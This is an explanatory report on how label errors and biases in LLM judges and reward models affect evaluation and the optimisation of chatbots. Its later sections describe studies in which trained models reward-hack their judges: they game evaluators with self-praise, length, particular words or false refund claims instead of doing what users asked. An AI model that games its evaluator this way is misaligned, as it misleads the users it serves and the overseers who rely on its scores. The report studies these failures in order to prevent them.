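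Its weights would make a poor filter. In a test with 20% random flips, only 30.1% of the labels in the most down-weighted fifth were wrong, so deleting that fifth would lower the error rate only to 17.5%. By the multiplier from the previous section, 100 pairs with 20% errors are worth 36 clean pairs, while the 80 pairs left after deletion would be worth 34. Deleting labels is better than keeping them only if the filter is considerably more precise than this.

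### Repairing the examples in a judge's prompt

Balancing the verdicts is the easiest repair. A company can choose equal numbers of accepted and rejected answers or, for a pairwise judge, swap the order of the answers in some examples so that "A" and "B" are equally common. This removes the skew that made the video-question judge too lenient, but it doesn't remove the label errors. If half of all answers are good, and annotators accept every good answer and 40% of bad ones, 29% of "accept" labels are wrong. A balanced prompt with two "accept" labels then has a 49% chance of containing at least one wrong label.

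Calibration adjusts the judge's verdicts instead of the examples. Suppose a judge gives "accept" a probability of 80% on items that are equally likely to be good or bad and offer no clue either way. Its prior odds are then 4 to 1 in favour of accepting. If it gives "accept" a probability of 70% on a real answer, or odds of 2.3 to 1, dividing by 4 leaves odds of 0.58 to 1, and the calibrated verdict is "reject". Neutral items are hard to find. A blank answer isn't neutral, because a good judge should reject it, so the company needs a small set of carefully checked answers to set the threshold.

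Moving the threshold may achieve little. *AutoRefine* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Meta on a judge that scores code changes written by an AI agent. The judge's agreement with software test results, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.36 with its default threshold and 0.33 with one chosen on the training data. Even the best threshold for the test set reached only 0.42, whereas rewriting the prompt raised agreement to 0.60. The test set contained only 13 failures among 85 tasks, and the labels were reliable, so the result is weak evidence about how well calibration repairs the effect of wrong examples.

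Averaging verdicts over several prompts protects against a prompt that happens to contain several wrong labels. At a 20% error rate, 18% of four-example prompts contain at least two wrong labels. If only those prompts mislead the judge, a majority vote over five separately drawn prompts would go wrong about 4% of the time. But this takes 20 labels and five judge calls per verdict. Using the 20 labels to label each of four examples five times, and taking the majority label for each, reduces the chance of two or more errors to 2% and needs only one call per verdict. None of the judge experiments described earlier tested averaging on wrong labels, so only this arithmetic supports it.

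A company that retrieves similar past cases for each item can compare their labels with those of their neighbours. Gao, Zhang and colleagues found that similar examples lose their advantage when many answers are wrong, and then proposed a method of this kind. It measures how improbable each example is under the language model, compares the result with those for its nearest neighbours, and replaces suspicious examples with neighbours that look cleaner. The method raised scores by up to 18.75 points on text-generation tasks, but its use in judges remains a proposal. It would also miss a bias that the neighbours share.

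The last resort is to delete the examples, making the judge zero-shot, but the company may struggle to measure whether this helps. If the judges with and without examples disagree on 10% of pairs, the company needs nearly 1,000 correctly labelled pairs to measure the difference in their accuracy to within 2 percentage points. With fewer test pairs, checking the examples by hand is a better use of time.

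### Tuning a prompt on noisy labels

An automatic prompt optimiser can also write the judge's prompt. It proposes many versions of the instructions or examples, measures how often the judge agrees with a set of development labels under each one, and keeps the best. No weights change, but the labels influence every sentence of the prompt, so errors in them can do more damage than a few wrong examples.

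Random errors make the choice between prompts less reliable. Suppose one prompt is right on 85% of pairs and another on 80%, and their verdicts differ on 15%. With 100 correct development labels, the worse prompt scores higher about 10% of the time. If 20% of the labels are wrong, that rises to about 22%. A bias that annotators share is more dangerous, because the optimiser can select prompts that reproduce it. A prompt that makes the judge always pick the longer answer would match more of the length-biased annotators' labels than a perfectly accurate one, so an optimiser that tried both would keep the biased prompt.

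Two recent experiments come close to testing this. In *PromptOps*, a framework for keeping judges up to date, Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) repeatedly optimised prompts on a stream of 500 rated chatbot replies and changed the distribution of ratings partway through. They compared a GPT judge's typical error with its error under the original prompt. With an optimiser that rewrites the scoring rubric, the error was 58% smaller before the change, 12% larger immediately after it, and 25% smaller after further optimisation. The judge received accurate feedback throughout, so its prompt had probably specialised to correct labels. It could presumably also specialise to consistent errors, but Kleinkop and colleagues didn't test that.

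Shahidi and colleagues started with 185 labels recording whether engineers merged or abandoned each code change, and flipped 25% of them at random. Before optimisation, a second language model, the "teacher", read each change with its label and discarded the label if nothing in the change explained it. The teacher discarded 13 of the 24 false "abandoned" labels, but only 16 of the 73 correct ones. The overall error rate fell from 24.9% to 20.4%.

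The remaining errors were more one-sided. The flips had also marked 22 abandoned changes as merged, and the teacher kept 19 of those wrong labels. Wrong labels had been split almost evenly between the two verdicts, but afterwards 19 marked a bad change as merged and 11 marked a good one as abandoned, so a judge tuned on them could become too lenient. Shahidi and colleagues had designed the teacher to protect good changes, and they note that its prompt can be adjusted.

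In a second test, the teacher reduced the error rate from 25.2% to 14.0%, but only by discarding nearly all the "fail" labels, right or wrong. The failures showed up only in hidden tests, so a correct "fail" label could look as inexplicable as a flipped one. Shahidi and colleagues report the error rates of the filtered labels but not the accuracy of a judge tuned on them, so whether filtering improves the judge remains open.

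People can read an optimised prompt, unlike a reward model's weights. If the optimiser has added a rule favouring detailed answers, someone at the company can spot it and delete it. The company should also choose the final prompt using a separate set of carefully checked labels.

### Sending uncertain pairs to a judge

A reward model and a prompted judge can also work together. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on 6,766 preference pairs. The model processes both answers in a pair together and estimates how far the pair is from its training data. If that estimate exceeds a threshold, the pair goes to DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model used as a zero-shot judge. As a control, the researchers sent DeepSeek-R1 the same number of randomly chosen pairs.

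| Test and share sent to the judge | Accuracy, uncertain pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, none | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| RewardBench, 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| RewardBench, 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| RewardBench, all | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench, none | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| RM-Bench, 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| RM-Bench, 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| RM-Bench, all | 88.1% | 88.1% |

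On RewardBench, sending 42.5% of pairs to the judge achieved most of its advantage over the reward model and took 609 seconds. Sending every pair took 1,113 seconds, and using the reward model alone took 107. The judge took longer on uncertain pairs than on random ones, but sending it the uncertain pairs was still more accurate for the time used.

Xu and colleagues distinguish two reasons for uncertainty, and the router uses only the first. The first is that a pair is unlike anything in the training data, so a judge with broader knowledge can help. The second is that the answers are so close that people would disagree about them, and another opinion adds little.

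This makes it a weak defence against label errors, which the study didn't test. Randomly flipped labels push the reward model's predictions towards 50%, as closely matched answers do, without making the pairs any less familiar. The formula for unfamiliarity gives training pairs more weight when their predictions are near 50%, so other things being equal, flipped labels would make new pairs seem more familiar. A reward model that has learned to prefer long answers would make confident predictions on ordinary pairs of long and short answers, and the software would never send them to the judge.

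A company could instead run both evaluators on every pair and have a person check the disagreements. How well that works depends on how often the two make the same mistakes. Suppose the reward model is wrong on 20% of pairs and the judge on 15%. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 3% of pairs and they disagree on 29%. If a careful person settles the disagreements correctly, only 3% of the final verdicts are wrong. If both are instead wrong on 10% of pairs, they disagree on just 15%, and 10% of the final verdicts are wrong even after the person's review.

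The judge and the reward model are more likely to make independent errors when they come from different starting models and the judge has seen none of the reward model's labels. Independence is less likely when the same annotators labelled examples for both, or when the judge wrote the reward model's training labels. Separate labels aren't always enough, since *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found that judges and reward models both chose personalised answers more often than users did. The company can measure the overlap by counting how many of a few hundred correctly labelled pairs both get wrong.

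### The cost of undoing an error

If someone notices that Example 4 in the support judge's prompt has the wrong label, they can change one letter and the next verdict will use the correct label. Finding a harmful example also takes little work. The company can read all four examples, or remove them one at a time and rerun the judge on 250 test pairs each time, which takes 1,000 verdicts. Repeating the verdicts the judge has already given may take more work.

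To reduce the damage in a reward model, someone has to find the label errors and then retrain the model. Duan and colleagues report that full training on a public dataset of about 80,000 pairs took 3.9 hours for a 2-billion-parameter model and 11.7 hours for an 8-billion-parameter model. Training ten of the larger models to vote on suspect labels, and then training a final one, would take about 129 hours on the same hardware.

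One misclick among 10,000 labels isn't worth that effort. A shared bias might be, but finding it by hand takes a lot of work. If the length-biased annotators labelled 10,000 pairs, 8,590 of their labels would favour the longer answer. The company would need annotators without that bias to recheck all 8,590 and find the 1,800 that are wrong.

The company could replace the biased examples in a judge's prompt within minutes and add an instruction not to reward length. But if the judge prefers long answers even without examples, replacing them won't remove that preference. The company would then have to test whether the instruction works, and switch to another model if it doesn't.

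## What happens when an AI model is optimised against either one?

Optimising a chatbot against an evaluator favours the answers that the evaluator overrates, so the results can be poor even if the evaluator is accurate on average. Scattered label errors mostly reduce how much the chatbot improves. Errors tied to a feature such as length are more dangerous, because the chatbot can learn to produce that feature. Both prompted judges and reward models make such errors.

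### Why optimisation finds overrated answers

The support company can optimise in two ways. In best-of-N selection, the chatbot writes N answers to each question and the company sends the one the evaluator scores highest. In reinforcement learning, the company repeatedly adjusts the chatbot's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

Suppose 1% of the chatbot's answers falsely say that a refund is already on its way, and the evaluator gives those answers its top score. Only about 2% of random pairs contain such an answer, so the mistake lowers the evaluator's accuracy by at most 2 points. If the company sends the highest-scoring of 4 answers, about 4% of customers get the false claim. If it sends the highest-scoring of 64, 47% do. Reinforcement learning could push the share towards 100%, because every answer with the false claim earns the top score.

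Ordinary scoring errors have a milder effect. Suppose the true quality of answers and the evaluator's errors are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1 point. This evaluator ranks 75% of random pairs correctly. The highest-scoring of 64 answers scores 3.3 points above the mean on average, but its true quality is only about 1.65 points above the mean. Selection still helps, but less than with a perfect evaluator, which would have gained 2.3 points.

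### Optimising on noisy preferences

Wu tested best-of-N selection with the reward models he had trained on HH-RLHF at different swap rates. A small chat model, Gemma-3n-E4B, wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. Each reward model picked its highest-scoring answer from sets of 1 to 64, and a reference scorer rated the picks. With no labels swapped, selection raised the reference score by 0.335. The gain shrank as the swap rate rose and was about zero at 50%.

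The highest score from every reward model kept rising as the sets grew, even at 50%. Adding candidates can never lower the highest score in a set, even if the scores are random, so a company can't treat a rising score as evidence that its answers are getting better.

The reference scorer was the same kind of reward model, trained on the unswapped labels. It would have learned any bias in HH-RLHF's original labels, so the test may miss harm from errors that the scorer shares with the corrupted models. The scorer also slightly favoured long answers, though less than most of the corrupted models.

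Gao and colleagues, whose 20–40% estimate of label noise appeared earlier, found a similar pattern in an early study that trained the chatbot itself on noisy preferences. They used direct preference optimisation to train a 770-million-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts and answer users' questions. They took the correct preferences from a larger reward model, which they also used to measure how often the trained model's outputs beat the original model's.

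Below a 30% error rate, each additional 10 points of label error lowered this win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20–30 points. Training still helped at 45%, but at 50% the trained model lost to the original more often than it won. Keeping the model closer to its starting point didn't generally protect it from label errors.

Gao and colleagues also found no significant difference between random flips, errors concentrated on close pairs, and random mistakes in the score of each answer. None of these errors systematically favoured a feature such as length, so the result is only weak evidence about biased annotators.

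Experiments with reinforcement learning show similar results. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reports that 15% label noise in the reward models' training data lowered the reference reward for every training method it tested. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) found that combining several reward models reduced the harm from optimising too far, at both 25% and 35% label noise. Combining models, like voting on suspect labels, can only help with errors that the models don't share.

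### How much improvement the labels can support

Aouad and colleagues studied how the possible improvement depends on the number of comparisons, M, and the optimisation budget, K. K limits how far the optimised chatbot can move from the original in KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Best-of-N selection uses a budget of about ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is 0.6 for 4 answers, 3.2 for 64 and 8.0 for 8,192.

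Their scaling law is

gain ∝ √min(K, ln M).

The square root comes from the normal distribution. If answer quality has a standard deviation of σ, the best of N answers is about σ√(2 ln N) above average when N is large, and ln N is close to the budget K. The labels impose a second limit, and the lower of the two determines the gain. A set of M comparisons covers at most 2M answers, so even a developer who used the labels perfectly could only find the best of those 2M.

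Because of the logarithm, extra labels help optimisation much less than one might expect. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √ln M by 40%, and doubling it from its value at 600 would take about 130 billion comparisons.

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues treated the preferences of a 70-billion-parameter reward model as correct and trained much smaller reward models on them. They then selected from up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest reward model, with 0.6 billion parameters, √ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gain, compared with 99.0% for ln M and 80.3% for √M. The advantage of √ln M over ln M was clearer for the larger reward models.

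The same trend appeared in the noisy version of the experiment described earlier, in which 33.6% of the 300,000 labels differed by chance from their noiseless values. √ln M explained 95.1% of the variation for the smallest model and 96.3% for the second smallest, compared with 98.9% for the second smallest without noise. These percentages measure how well the curve fits, not how high it is, so they don't show how much the noise reduced improvement. Aouad and colleagues suggest that it takes more comparisons for the law to emerge clearly when labels are noisy.

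The law probably also holds for symmetric flips below 50%, because the proof ranks answers by the share of comparisons they win, and such flips don't change that order. If so, the law can be combined with the earlier multiplier for label errors. The table combines the two for 10,000 labels, assuming that the labels, not the budget, limit the gain.

| Wrong labels | Equivalent clean labels | √ln M | Change |
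|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10,000 | 3.03 | – |
| 20% | 3,600 | 2.86 | −6% |
| 30% | 1,600 | 2.72 | −11% |
| 40% | 400 | 2.45 | −19% |
| 45% | 100 | 2.15 | −29% |

The losses start small and then accelerate, as Gao and colleagues also found, though they measured win rates with a different training method. The losses here are calculated from two separate results, so the agreement may be partly luck. The calculation also doesn't apply to shared biases, which more labels don't correct.

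### What happens when a judge does the scoring

Judges can also mislead a model in training, even when they agree well with a better evaluator on ordinary answers. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, compared judges that write out their reasoning before scoring with judges that score immediately. They fine-tuned both kinds on scores from a stronger reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, then used them to train three chat models by reinforcement learning.

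The table shows how well each judge agreed with the reference judge before the chat models were trained, and what happened afterwards. Agreement is measured on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

| Fine-tuned judge | Agreement | Did the reference scores end high? |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.8 | No |
| The same, with a written rubric for each task | 89.7 | No |
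| 4 billion, reasoning, without the reference judge's reasoning as training data | 85.1 | No |
| 4 billion, reasoning, with the reference judge's reasoning as training data | 85.9 | Yes |

In every case, the chat models eventually got near-maximum scores from the judge used to train them. Training against the judge with the highest agreement in the table still produced models that the reference judge scored poorly, but training against a judge with lower agreement and less than a third as many parameters did not. Using larger judges without reasoning only delayed the problem.

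The one apparent success was misleading too. When Liu and colleagues read more than 100 outputs from one of the chat models, they found that it had learned to get high scores from the judge instead of doing what users asked. Its outputs also got high scores from GPT-4.1, the judge in a public test called Arena-Hard. The model has only 8 billion parameters, but it scored 89.6% on creative writing in that test, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. Warnings in the reference judge's prompt didn't solve the problem.

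These judges had learned from thousands of labels, so they are more like reward models than like the support company's prompted judge. Liu and colleagues also tried a 4-billion-parameter model as a judge without fine-tuning it. The scores it gave rose quickly during training, but the reference judge's scores showed only limited improvement.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter chat model on medical and science questions. A prompted judge, either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, decided which items on a written list of criteria each answer met. Three other models formed a reference panel.

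The researchers counted the criteria that the judge had just started to mark as met but that all three panel members rejected. The shares in the last two columns give important criteria more weight.

| Judge and subject | Criteria wrongly marked as met before training | New credits rejected, early in training | New credits rejected, late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 10.3% | 39% | 65% |
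| GPT-4o-mini, science | 19.8% | 63% | 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | 4.8% | 15–21% | 15–21% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 5.5% | 19–28% | 19–28% |

The first column counts errors among all criteria, so it isn't directly comparable with the others. The late rise for GPT-4o-mini could also be partly because the chat model had run out of real improvements, which would leave a larger share of mistaken credits. But quality also fell on an outside medical test, HealthBench. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the HealthBench score peaked at training step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, whereas with GPT-OSS-120B it was still rising at the end.

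A better judge can't correct poor instructions, however. Even when a model was trained with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, strong judges preferred its answers to the original model's only if they used the list of criteria, and preferred the original model's without it. The criteria mostly rewarded completeness, and the trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate and less concise.

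Both studies show that optimisation can exploit a prompted judge's existing errors. Neither varied the number of wrong labels in the judge's prompt, so they don't show how much mislabelled examples would worsen the problem.

### Which errors cancel

Best-of-N selection depends only on how the evaluator ranks answers to the same question, so a judge that is equally lenient towards every answer picks the same one as a strict judge, unless its scores reach the top of the scale. An error that depends on an answer's length changes the ranking. The scores in this table are invented.

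| Answer to the refund question | True quality | 2 points too lenient | 5 points too lenient, maximum 10 | 1 extra point per 50 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full steps, 50 words | 6 | 8 | 10 | 7 |
| Partial steps, 150 words | 5 | 7 | 10 | 8 |
| Apology only, 250 words | 2 | 4 | 7 | 7 |

Adding a constant to every score often has similarly little effect in reinforcement learning. Liu et al. and Mahmoud et al. both used group relative policy optimisation, which compares each answer's score with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt. Adding 2 points to every score also raises the average by 2, so the training signal stays the same. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) applies the same reasoning to monitoring. A fixed bias in either the training judge or a stronger reference judge shifts that judge's score curve by a constant, so it can't explain why the two curves move apart during training.

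Leniency does matter for a judge that only accepts or rejects, because it creates more ties. The video-question judge with three "Yes" examples accepted 86% of answers, and only 62% of those were good by human consensus. With the two balanced sets of examples, 64% and 70% of the accepted answers were good. Of all the answers, accepted or not, 57% were good. If the same rates held for several answers to one question, a company that picked at random among those the lenient judge accepted would do only slightly better than by picking at random from all the answers.

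Numerical scores can produce ties too. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. Its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores overall, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Much of the overall agreement came from recognising which prompts had generally good or bad answers, which doesn't help to choose between answers to the same prompt. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave both answers the same score in 67% of pairs. Selecting the answer it scored highest achieved 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have.

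On 7,000 pairs of answers, the judge achieved 61% of the possible improvement when it compared the two answers directly, and 21% when it scored them separately. A company that uses a prompted judge for selection should therefore measure how well the judge ranks answers to the same question, and try having it compare answers in pairs if there are many ties.

Errors tied to a feature of the answer don't cancel out with either a prompted judge or a trained reward model. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately added such errors to a prompted judge's scores. The judge's ordinary score was the clean reward, and the biased reward added 0.5 whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as particular words or self-praise. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on two tasks, with a separate run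 for each of four features per task. In six of the eight runs, the biased reward kept rising while the clean reward stalled or fell.

The next table gives the models' scores on separate tests of the same skills. It leaves out the two runs in which the model didn't exploit the bias.

| Training | Following instructions | Health questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Unbiased judge | 33.3 | 47.4 |
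| Bonus for particular words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |
| Bonus for a format | 27.3 | – |
| Bonus for a tone | – | 43.2 |

All three biased judges made the model worse at following instructions than before training. On health questions, the model still improved with two of the three, but by less. The bonus was large, since the researchers counted any answer with a clean score above 0.5 as successful. Real biases may be smaller.

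The model exploited a bias sooner when the favoured feature already tended to appear in good answers. Exploitation began anywhere from step 68 to step 478. A bias towards length could therefore be easy to exploit in support answers, because longer answers are often better, up to a point.

Both kinds of evaluator can mistakenly reward length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that training on human feedback greatly amplifies a slight preference for length in the data. In *How2Everything* (2026), models trained against a judge to write instructions produced outputs up to 1.34–1.53 times as long as the reference texts, and their scores rose sharply. Adding a separate reward for staying near the reference length kept the outputs close to it.

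Correcting for length can go too far. In one study that *Reward Bias Substitution* cites, two such corrections lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators preferred the longer answer.

For the support company, the main danger with a reward model is therefore a bias that annotators share. If wrong examples only make a judge more lenient, most of the effect cancels out. But if the judge copies a mislabelled example that favours an apology, it overrates replies that apologise, and the chatbot can learn to apologise more.

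### When to stop optimising

A company can limit the damage by stopping the optimisation before quality falls, but it can't tell from the evaluator's score when to stop. Aouad and colleagues found the best number of candidates using the correct scores, which a company wouldn't have. In all four of Mahmoud and colleagues' main runs, the training judge's score was highest at or near the end, even when the panel's score had peaked much earlier.

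Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no second judge. They gave the chat model the list of criteria, had it write ten answers to each prompt, and measured how much less probable the same answers were when the model didn't have the list. This gap shrinks as the model learns to meet the criteria without seeing them. Within each run, the signal correlated with the panel's score at 0.91–0.97 and peaked within 100 training steps of the panel's peak. The signal can't detect flaws in the criteria.

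The company can also check progress with a judge from another developer, but the chat model that Liu and colleagues inspected had learned to get high scores from more than one judge. People should therefore read a sample of the optimised answers, including the highest-scoring ones, before customers receive them.
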